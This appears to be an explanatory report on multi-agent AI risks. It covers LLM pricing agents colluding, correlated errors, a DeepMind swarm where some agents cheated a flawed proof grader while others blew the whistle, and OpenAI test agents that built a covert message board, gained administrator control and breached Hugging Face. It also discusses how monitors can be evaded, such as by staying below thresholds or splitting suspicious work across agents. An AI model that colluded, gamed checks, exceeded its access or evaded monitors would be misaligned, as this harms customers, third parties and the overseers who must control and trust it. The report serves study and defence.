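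How much agents collude also depends on the model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) ran a similar game with nine models and scored profits on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and 0.27. Most of the small open models earned less than the competitive profit, apparently because they were poor at setting prices. Stronger models may explain why Anthropic's agents colluded in larger groups than the DeepSeek agents could.

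### Why matching prices prove little

Agents can match prices without reasoning about punishment or future profit. Competing sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same price, though a lower one than colluding sellers would. Copies of one model may choose the same price because they see the same data, just as Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. An agent could also follow a simple rule, such as copying the lowest price on the board. Because any of these could make prices match to the penny, an observer also needs to know how far prices are above the competitive level and what happens when a seller cuts its price.

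A better test is to change an agent's reasoning and see whether its price changes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues that did this. Their agents kept written notes between rounds. The researchers returned a finished game to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war, and reran the game from there. The agent charged significantly more than it had the first time. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation can raise an agent's prices, though it does not show that this fear causes every case of high prices.

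Garra repeated the main experiment with a DeepSeek model and found that agents charged about one or two cents more if a rival had charged 10 cents more in the previous round. This response was stronger with the instructions that led to lower prices, so following a rival's price is not a reliable sign of collusion either.

Reading the agents' chains of thought only partly helps. Lee and Park compared what agents wrote with how they set prices. Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly about cooperating with its rivals, so an inspector reading its chain of thought could have caught it. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices more accurately than any other model but still charged above the competitive level, which shows that a market can work badly for customers even when an agent accurately explains its pricing.

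### Instructions, penalties and informers

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the results are inconsistent. *Position* reports that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 continued to collude after such an instruction. In a test by Keppo and colleagues, two GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31 without the instruction and $1.04 with it. The goods cost $1.00, so with the instruction, the agents gave up nearly all their profit, including what they could have earned by competing.

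Garra compared three measures in a market with two sellers. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Measure | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| An automatic deduction from profits that grows with overcharging | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 |

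Garra did not tell the agents how the deduction worked. They saw only their reduced profits, but they still lowered their prices. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, which a regulator would find hard to justify. Each figure comes from only seven runs, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the exact values.

The wording of the original task mattered more than the warning. All the agents in the table had instructions to avoid anything that undermined profitability. When the instructions instead mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 even without a countermeasure. But a remedy that relies on the seller's prompt is weak, because the seller writes the prompt and profits from high prices. A seller might even arrive at collusive instructions by accident, since *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic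 Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically tuning prompts for profit made collusion more stable, and that the effect carried over to new markets.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which of the methods authorities use against human cartels could work on AI agents. It covers sanctions, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and general governance.

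Rewards for informers work well against companies. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Banerjee proposes adapting this to pricing agents. The marketplace would promise to make up the lost revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate with cuts of their own. Retaliation would then no longer deter sellers from cutting prices, so prices should fall without the marketplace having to pay.

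Agents could abuse such a scheme by filing false reports, or by colluding and then taking turns to report it and collect the reward. A more basic problem is that an agent that drifted into high prices without making an agreement may have nothing to report, unlike a manager in a cartel, who knows about the agreement and can hand over the emails.

Another approach is to make price cuts harder for rivals to see. Suppose a rival notices a cut with probability ρ. For two sellers, a formula from Keppo and colleagues then simplifies to

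δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If rivals notice every cut, δ must be at least 0.5, as before. If they notice one cut in four, it must be at least 0.8. In the experiment, hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered the price with the DeepSeek model from 22% above the competitive level to 7%, as the formula predicts. With GPT-5-mini, it fell only from 57% to 42%. Hiding prices is also awkward in an ordinary shop or marketplace, where customers need to see them.

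Mixing different agents also gives uneven results. A language model and an older kind of learning program never settled on a common price. But a large and a small DeepSeek model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as two large ones did, because the small model learned to follow the larger model's lead.

### A market with public rules and fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of sanctions. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products. They could collude by dividing the market, each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. The agents running the firms could not send messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes between rounds.

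The experiment compared three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules beyond maximising long-run profit. In another, their prompts prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might be watching. In the third, a separate program enforced public rules. There were six pairs of agents, three with two copies of one model and three with different models. Each pair played 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

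The enforcement program used fixed thresholds, not a language model, to check the firms' output for sudden simultaneous changes, suspiciously similar quantities, high concentration and specialisation in one product. A firm that crossed a threshold received a warning. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit that reduced the fine. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

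The design rests on a simple condition. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from colluding, p the chance that the program detects it and imposes a sanction, and S the expected cost of that sanction. Colluding does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ

Suppose colluding earns an extra $300 a round and the program catches it 20% of the time. The sanction then has to be at least $1,500 to deter collusion. The agents do not have to believe that collusion is wrong, as long as they respond to losing money.

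Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counted as severe if, for example, concentration was more than 80% above the level expected from competing firms.

| | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Public rules and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
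| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The prohibition made almost no difference overall. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average grade even rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though this may be chance, since there were 15 runs per condition. Sanctions lowered the grade for all six pairs. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is a reason not to rely on mixing models as a safeguard.

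The threat of sanctions rarely worked by itself. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It issued nearly five fines per run on average, so agents mostly seem to have changed their behavior after losing money. The program also refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

The program punished concentration and specialisation, the grades measured the same two things, and the notices advised firms to diversify. The result is therefore clear evidence that sanctions stopped firms from dividing the market, but much weaker evidence about whether customers were better off. A firm that can make one product more cheaply has a legitimate reason to specialise in it, and fining it for that could raise costs. Agents might also learn to stay just below the thresholds, which is why Reid and colleagues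 advise keeping the triggers of automatic controls secret. The published examples of the notices name the patterns under scrutiny but not the exact limits.

A marketplace operator could run a similar scheme, since it sees every sale and can withhold payments. The scheme would first need testing with many more than two firms, and the operator would need a way to recognise the same seller over time. Idowu and colleagues point out that an owner can copy, slightly modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. Fines and suspensions therefore have to apply to the business behind the agent, or the seller can return the next day with a clean record.

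## How errors and cheating spread between agents

The agents in the pricing games earned more by behaving alike. When agents are supposed to find the right answer, behaving alike usually does harm, because if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without any contact. If they share a store, they can also pick up a mistake that only one of them made. In a Google DeepMind experiment in 2026, cheating spread through a group of agents this way.

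### Why copies make the same mistakes

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its harness and its context. When all three are the same, agents differ only by chance, because a model picks each word partly at random. Anthropic found little variety among such agents. In one test, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop", though almost any name would have done. In another, agents wrote short stories for a workshop with no guidance on the subject. Several agents, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

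A shared branch name causes only brief confusion, but the same tendency can lead to expensive mistakes. Suppose 100 agents process a company's invoices, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule in any given month. If the agents err independently, about one of them gets it wrong each month, and its results stand out from the other 99. If they always err together, then in about one month out of 100 every invoice is wrong, and nothing looks unusual because the agents' results all match. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents could also misbehave together when something in their situation prompts it.

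Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Chance is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. However, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make errors more varied.

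### Counting independent judgments

A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judgments that a group of similar agents is worth. Suppose n agents each estimate some quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

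The average of m independent agents has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.5, m is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Error correlation ρ | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
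| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for averages when all the agents' errors have the same variance. It is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a vote. For votes, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of three models that predict share prices, uses a standard model of correlated voters. In that voting model, if each of three voters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent but only 81.6% of the time when the correlation is 0.5, so the correlation removes most of the benefit of voting.

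Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between errors in a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time.

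People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. This cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth only about two judges when asked to choose the better of two AI answers, a test where the right choice was fixed in advance.

### Agents that check other agents

Many operators have a second agent review the first one's work. Suppose both agents would get 10% of tasks wrong, and the reviewer checks an answer by working it out again. A mistake gets through only if both agents make it. Writing p for the error rate, the chance of this is

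p² + ρp(1 − p)

assuming that two wrong agents give the same wrong answer. With independent errors, 1% of answers are wrong after the review. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% are. The review then removes less than half of the mistakes instead of nine in ten.

Agreement between similar agents is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement was more informative, since the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% on the other pairs. An operator can use disagreement to decide which answers need a different kind of check.

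AI judges also tend to favour work containing mistakes they would make themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company.

A vote can even discard a right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, though some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, so that figure exaggerates what the group knew. The vote did worse than the best model because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

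Some agents hardly check the work they review. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, watched teams of agents build software and approve each other's work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced way of ranking news articles approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning that the plan conflicted with its own work. A program that runs new tests or verifies a proof does not share the model's blind spots, so it is usually a better check than another copy of the model.

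### How a common store multiplies an error

When agents share a data store, one agent can save a false claim and a second can repeat it in different words. A third can then find two entries that seem to confirm each other, even though the second entry added no new evidence.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents work with invented facts for six rounds. The agents could add claims to a shared memory, and at the end another agent answered questions using only that memory. When the memory held a false claim and nothing contradicting it, this last agent repeated the claim in 97–99% of its answers. It could hardly have done better without another source, but an agent that takes over a team's notes is often in the same position.

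The study also compared rules for deciding which claims to store. The ranges below cover teams running on four different models.

| Rule for storing a claim | False claims stored | True claims stored |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 100% |
| Ask a model to judge the claim | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Require two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| Require a recent, authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

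The judging models rejected true claims about as often as false ones. Requiring two independent sources was worse, because it rejected a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones. The rule based on the type of source worked best. It reduced the last agent's false answers to 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for the other rules that still let it answer most questions. But it depends on honest labels, and it produced no right answers in scenarios that lacked an authoritative source.

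### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

Agents can also judge a claim by its source's track record. Anthropic tested whether they do this in episodes where an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so if two gave a road's speed as 60 and a third gave it as 20, the agent had a reason to doubt the third. Anthropic did not tell the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

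As the lying became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible policy in four different scenarios. But the test depended on contradictions between sources, and even a careful agent would find none if every source had copied the same false entry from a shared store.

In Anthropic's test with divided facts, the groups of four had the opposite problem, because they should have believed the lone member who had a decisive fact. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 chose correctly less often than a coin toss would have. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so sampling error is at most about five percentage points and doesn't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest.

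Human groups make a similar mistake. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

Telling agents to be more sceptical would probably help them deal with the lying scout but hurt them in the group discussion. Agents need to know which sources to trust, and people often judge this by reputation. An agent that starts with an empty context doesn't know who misled it before unless the operator keeps a record and supplies it.

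### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes what happened when agents shared their results automatically. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planned to study cheating. They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove using the Lean proof checker. Clark explains in *Import AI 472* that the problems ranged from simple exercises to open questions.

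The agents had three approved ways to communicate: a public board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all agents to study and permanently closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got credit. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get around verification.

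In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, got stuck and found a flaw that made the grader accept a conjecture nobody had proved. The false proofs went into the library like any others, and agents looking there for good techniques found them and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

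| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working until no problems were left |

The 14% figure includes the agents that never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 (37%) cheated. If the problems had lasted longer, more agents would have faced the choice, and the total could have been much higher. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in other runs, though the share of agents that cheated may vary.

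The agents that switched to cheating had two main reasons, both created by the experiment's design. They saw false proofs pass without penalty and concluded that the warning was a bluff. They also kept losing problems they were working on honestly to cheating agents, which needed a fraction of the effort. Agents on OpenAI's July message board had feared a check that did not exist, whereas agents in this experiment could see from the library that the threatened check was missing.

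Seeing a peer cheat may not be enough to make agents cheat when no rival is taking their work. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave single agents a programming task that they could not complete without changing a protected test. In 53 runs, Zhang told the agent that a peer had changed the test and got away with it, and no agent did the same. These agents had no rival, but most also had instructions not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. Zhang also used different models, so the comparison with DeepMind's agents is only suggestive.

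The whistleblowers acted without instruction. One agent, prover-beta, inspected the library and wrote to three others that "there is no math" in the false proofs. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test but declined to exploit the flaw. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others boycotted the work or asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

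None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent complaints through a feedback tool that they believed reached the organisers, but the researchers read the messages only after the run. The agents also could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it.

DeepMind's researchers argue that fixing graders one flaw at a time cannot keep up with cheating, and that a shared library needs rules, gradual penalties and a way to resolve disputes. They also note that agents could expose the fraud only because the library was open to all. Both points are reasonable, but the library helped the cheats more than the objectors. Prover-theta would have cheated without it, but many of the others would have had to find the flaw themselves.

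### Mixing models

Mixed teams make somewhat more varied mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a model debate questions from a hard multiple-choice test. However many copies took part, their answers were only about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. Mixing three families of models raised this limit to about 1.9. The models were small, and these numbers don't measure error alone, because variety also falls when all the agents are right. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation between two models was only about 0.05 higher when they came from the same company.

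Zhang's results are more favorable to mixing models. Teams of three agents shared a repository and a message board while working on a task that contained a hidden contradiction. Teams that combined models from three companies found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Zhang did not test teams made up entirely of either of the other two models, so the mixed teams may have done better because one of those models is better at this task. Agents in both kinds of team usually checked a peer's claim against the code before acting on it, which probably prevented more errors than the choice of models did.

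### Checking before sharing

In DeepMind's experiment, the grader awarded credit and published the proof in a single decision. An operator could separate these steps and add a proof to the library only after a second check that works differently from the first. A cheat would then have to pass both checks before other agents could copy it. It would also help to keep a problem open until the second check was complete, because honest agents would lose less by continuing to work on it.

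Most claims have no equivalent of a proof checker, and the rules that Li and colleagues tested, which had no information about which claims came from which, show how hard it is to filter them. Agents don't always declare what they have copied, so the store would need to record what each agent had read before writing an entry. When a claim turned out to be false, this record would give the operator a list of entries to re-examine, though it would not prove that one entry came from another.

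### A complaint route that reaches a person

The best evidence on complaints comes from *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026). Eight models worked on programming problems whose faulty tests rejected some correct solutions. Agents could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the tests. Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting a fault, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. Each condition had 360 runs.

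| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Agents solved as many problems with both measures as with neither, and they correctly identified the fault in 153 of their 154 reports. The tool's instructions also stated that reporting was always better than cheating, so some of the tool's effect may come from that sentence. All the cheating that remained with both measures came from two Gemini models, including the one DeepMind used, so another company's agents might have cheated less in DeepMind's experiment.

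Gomez tested agents working alone, so they had no rivals to accuse, but she cites research by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get competitors removed. Complaints within a team can also have no effect. In a simulated consultancy run by Shen and colleagues, agents ignored teammates that raised ethical concerns and then left those teammates out of later emails. With a newer model, the gap in ethical behaviour between teams and single agents almost disappeared in two of the study's three settings but remained in the third. An agent that objects therefore needs a way to reach someone outside the team.

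That person may also need help to act in time. DeepMind's agents used up the remaining problems in 27 minutes, so an organiser who read complaints once an hour could have missed the whole episode. A complaint could automatically pause new additions to the library until somebody had reviewed the complaint. The operator could require each complaint to include a test that a program can rerun, like prover-rho's, to prevent agents from using complaints to obstruct their rivals. The number of complaints matters less, since 24 copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

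## Monitoring many agents at once

Operators cannot count on agents to report each other. None of the 1,200 agents on the July message board alerted a person, so OpenAI had to find the board by watching its agents or the systems they used. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Most of that evidence is in one transcript when there is a single agent, but some of the evidence about a group appears only when someone compares the records of several agents.

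### Four levels of observation

A monitor can be a program that looks for known patterns, a language model that reads what agents write, or a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that operators now commonly use a language model to review an agent's tool calls and their results, its chain of thought, or both. This covers one agent at a time, but an operator with many agents can also look at their messages, the services they share and the results they produce together.

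| Level | What a monitor can read | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its chain of thought, tool calls and results | What other agents do with its work |
| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient, time and text | Anything sent through an unsanctioned channel |
| A shared service | Requests, uploads and changes, with the login used | The purpose, and which agent acted if several share a login |
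| Combined outcomes | Prices, test scores, spending, breakdowns | Which agents were responsible |

Idowu and colleagues recommend that platforms record all of this from the start, including the times and routes of messages and every read or write in shared memory. Reads are easy to leave out because they change nothing. But a log of writes alone looks the same whether a note in a package store is a stray file that no other agent opens or a channel that 50 agents read.

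Outcomes are often the easiest level to observe, since an operator will notice when a service stops working. But they tend to appear only after the agents have done whatever caused them.

### Why each record can look harmless

Suppose a company lets each of its agents download up to 1,000 customer records a day without approval. If fifty agents each download a different 900, they collect 45,000 records without any agent exceeding its limit. Each agent's chain of thought may mention only a small job that another agent asked it to do. Someone monitoring the agents can get the total from the database log, but can't tell from it whether they are preparing an annual report or copying the customer list. To find out, that person has to identify the agent that divided up the work and read its messages.

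Weak evidence from many agents can add up. Suppose each agent's record is 1.3 times as likely if the group is colluding as if it is working honestly. One such record is almost worthless, but 20 independent ones together are

1.3²⁰ ≈ 190

times as likely under collusion. Even so, if only one group in 1,000 colludes, the chance that this one does is still only about 16%. The records may also not be independent, because copies of one model often do the same odd thing for the same innocent reason.

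The monitor also has to work out which agents are working together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three agents out of 1,000, so a test that flags one innocent group in a million would flag about 166 of them. Logs from shared services narrow the search to agents that used the same folder or account at about the same time.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, 2026) looks for colluding subgroups of agents in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. In experiments on four models with downloadable weights, detectors trained on agents instructed to collude also worked in settings they had not seen in training. No single way of combining the agents' scores was best for every task. The detectors carried over only partly to agents that had begun to collude without instructions, as OpenAI's did. Customers who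 rent agents from a provider usually can't see the activations, so for now this method is mainly useful to providers.

Honest teamwork can resemble collusion, so *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tests monitors on innocent groups as well as guilty ones. Some innocent agents coordinate honestly in a private channel, and others are told to collude but refuse. In other innocent groups, agents openly state a preference, or all lean towards one option because of its cost. A monitor that raises an alarm for these groups is detecting agreement or secrecy, neither of which is misconduct in itself.

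The paper also distinguishes between catching only successful collusion and catching every attempt. Operators usually need to know about failed attempts too, because agents that fail in one place may try again elsewhere.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and another a week after the attack began. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

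| Date | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI reports no decision. |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
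| 4–5 July | The store failed under heavy use. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of accounts connected to the store. | Staff stopped the ExploitGym tests that day and linked them to Hugging Face the next. |

The clearest missed opportunity was on 27 June. The responders already knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, so a better detector would have given them little useful information. However, they seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights in the store the day before, since OpenAI first mentions that discovery in connection with 5 July. The agents kept their access for another eight days.

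The responders' knowledge also did not reach the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. When the store failed, they did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Yet an internal team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier, and on-call responders had found it again eight days before the failure. OpenAI does not explain whom either group told.

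The repairs on 5 and 6 July were sensible for a server that someone had broken into. But agents could still leave messages in folder names, and they soon did so on the July board. Someone who knew about the first board might have asked whether the rebuilt store still let one agent leave text for another.

OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the attack. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July came almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, and it concerned later activity inside OpenAI. While investigating that activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect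 them to the break-in.

Staff were slow to respond even to the successful alert. The tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blames greed. The published parts of the emails concern monitoring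 in general and do not mention the board, so they are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what executives knew about its agents.

It remains unclear why on-call staff let the June test continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning and almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. What is known about the sequence of warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account, though that account is unflattering to the company.

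### Testing a reasoning monitor on a past incident

Before July, OpenAI used language models to read agents' chains of thought, but mainly those of the coding agents its own staff used. It is now extending these monitors to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around security. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

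This last rule may matter more than the monitor. On 27 June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed evidence that nothing was wrong to let it continue. OpenAI is also drawing up triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It also plans to specify who can decide to pause a test.

A larger group can raise the chance that a reasoning monitor sounds at least one alarm, just as it raises the chance that at least one agent finds a channel. If a monitor detects the problem in only 5% of transcripts and its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 agents. More than 50 agents joined the July board within a few hours. However, a monitor that misinterprets one copy's reasoning may misinterpret the others' in the same way. It may also find nothing suspicious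 in the reasoning of an agent that was given a harmless-looking assignment and wasn't told the plan behind it.

The July agents' chains of thought were fairly easy to read. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none, possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. Training that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could teach agents to hide what they were doing.

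OpenAI states that its current monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. If so, it suggests that the transcripts contained enough evidence and that OpenAI lacked a system to read them in time.

A test on an old incident is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform on a new one. OpenAI knew what the agents had done and acknowledges that hindsight helped it search old transcripts for similar behaviour. That knowledge probably influenced the new monitor too. A fairer test would use an incident the monitor's developers had not studied, mixed in with ordinary transcripts.

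Replaying transcripts also cannot show how agents would have reacted to the monitor. The July agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and spent days looking for ways around it. If they had learned that a monitor was reading their reasoning, they might have written less openly.

A page "more than a day" before the breach could have protected Hugging Face but still come too late for a Modal customer. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 44 hours after agents broke into that customer's sandbox.

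OpenAI tried a different check, auto-review, on some of the July transcripts. In its coding product, auto-review has another model examine tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. It would probably have been less useful when the board began, because asking other agents for ideas looks much less dangerous than attacking a server.

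Future agents may be harder to monitor than those in July. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### False alarms and reading time

OpenAI's statement about its monitor does not include a rate of false alarms. Among thousands of agents, even a low rate produces a lot of alerts. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

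1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day

Suppose a monitor reviews a million agent actions and wrongly flags 1,000 of them. Checking those 1,000 alerts at five minutes each takes 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches nine, only nine of the 1,009 alerts are real, or less than 1%. Staff who see over 100 false alerts for every real one will tend to assume that the next one is false too.

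Grouping alerts by agent reduces the work. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 honest agents that take 100 actions each. About 950 of these agents trigger at least one false alert, but if the alerts are independent, only one or two agents trigger three or more. An operator could investigate only agents with three or more alerts, but that rule would miss a plan in which each agent does just one suspicious thing.

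Grouping alerts by shared service can catch such a plan. If the 1,000 false alerts are spread evenly over 100 services, each service has about one every two and a half hours. Fifty alerts in an hour about the same folder, each from a different agent, would be too many to be a coincidence. The agents might be using the folder as a channel, or something harmless about it might be setting off the monitor. Either way, a person can investigate all 50 alerts as one case.

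Having people read everything instead is not realistic. At ten seconds for each of the July board's 70,000 messages and files, one person would need

70,000 × 10 seconds = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

That is almost five 40-hour weeks. Five people could finish in a week, but the attack on Hugging Face began less than three days after the board started. Ten seconds per message is also optimistic, because many messages made sense only to a reader who knew what the agent had been working on.

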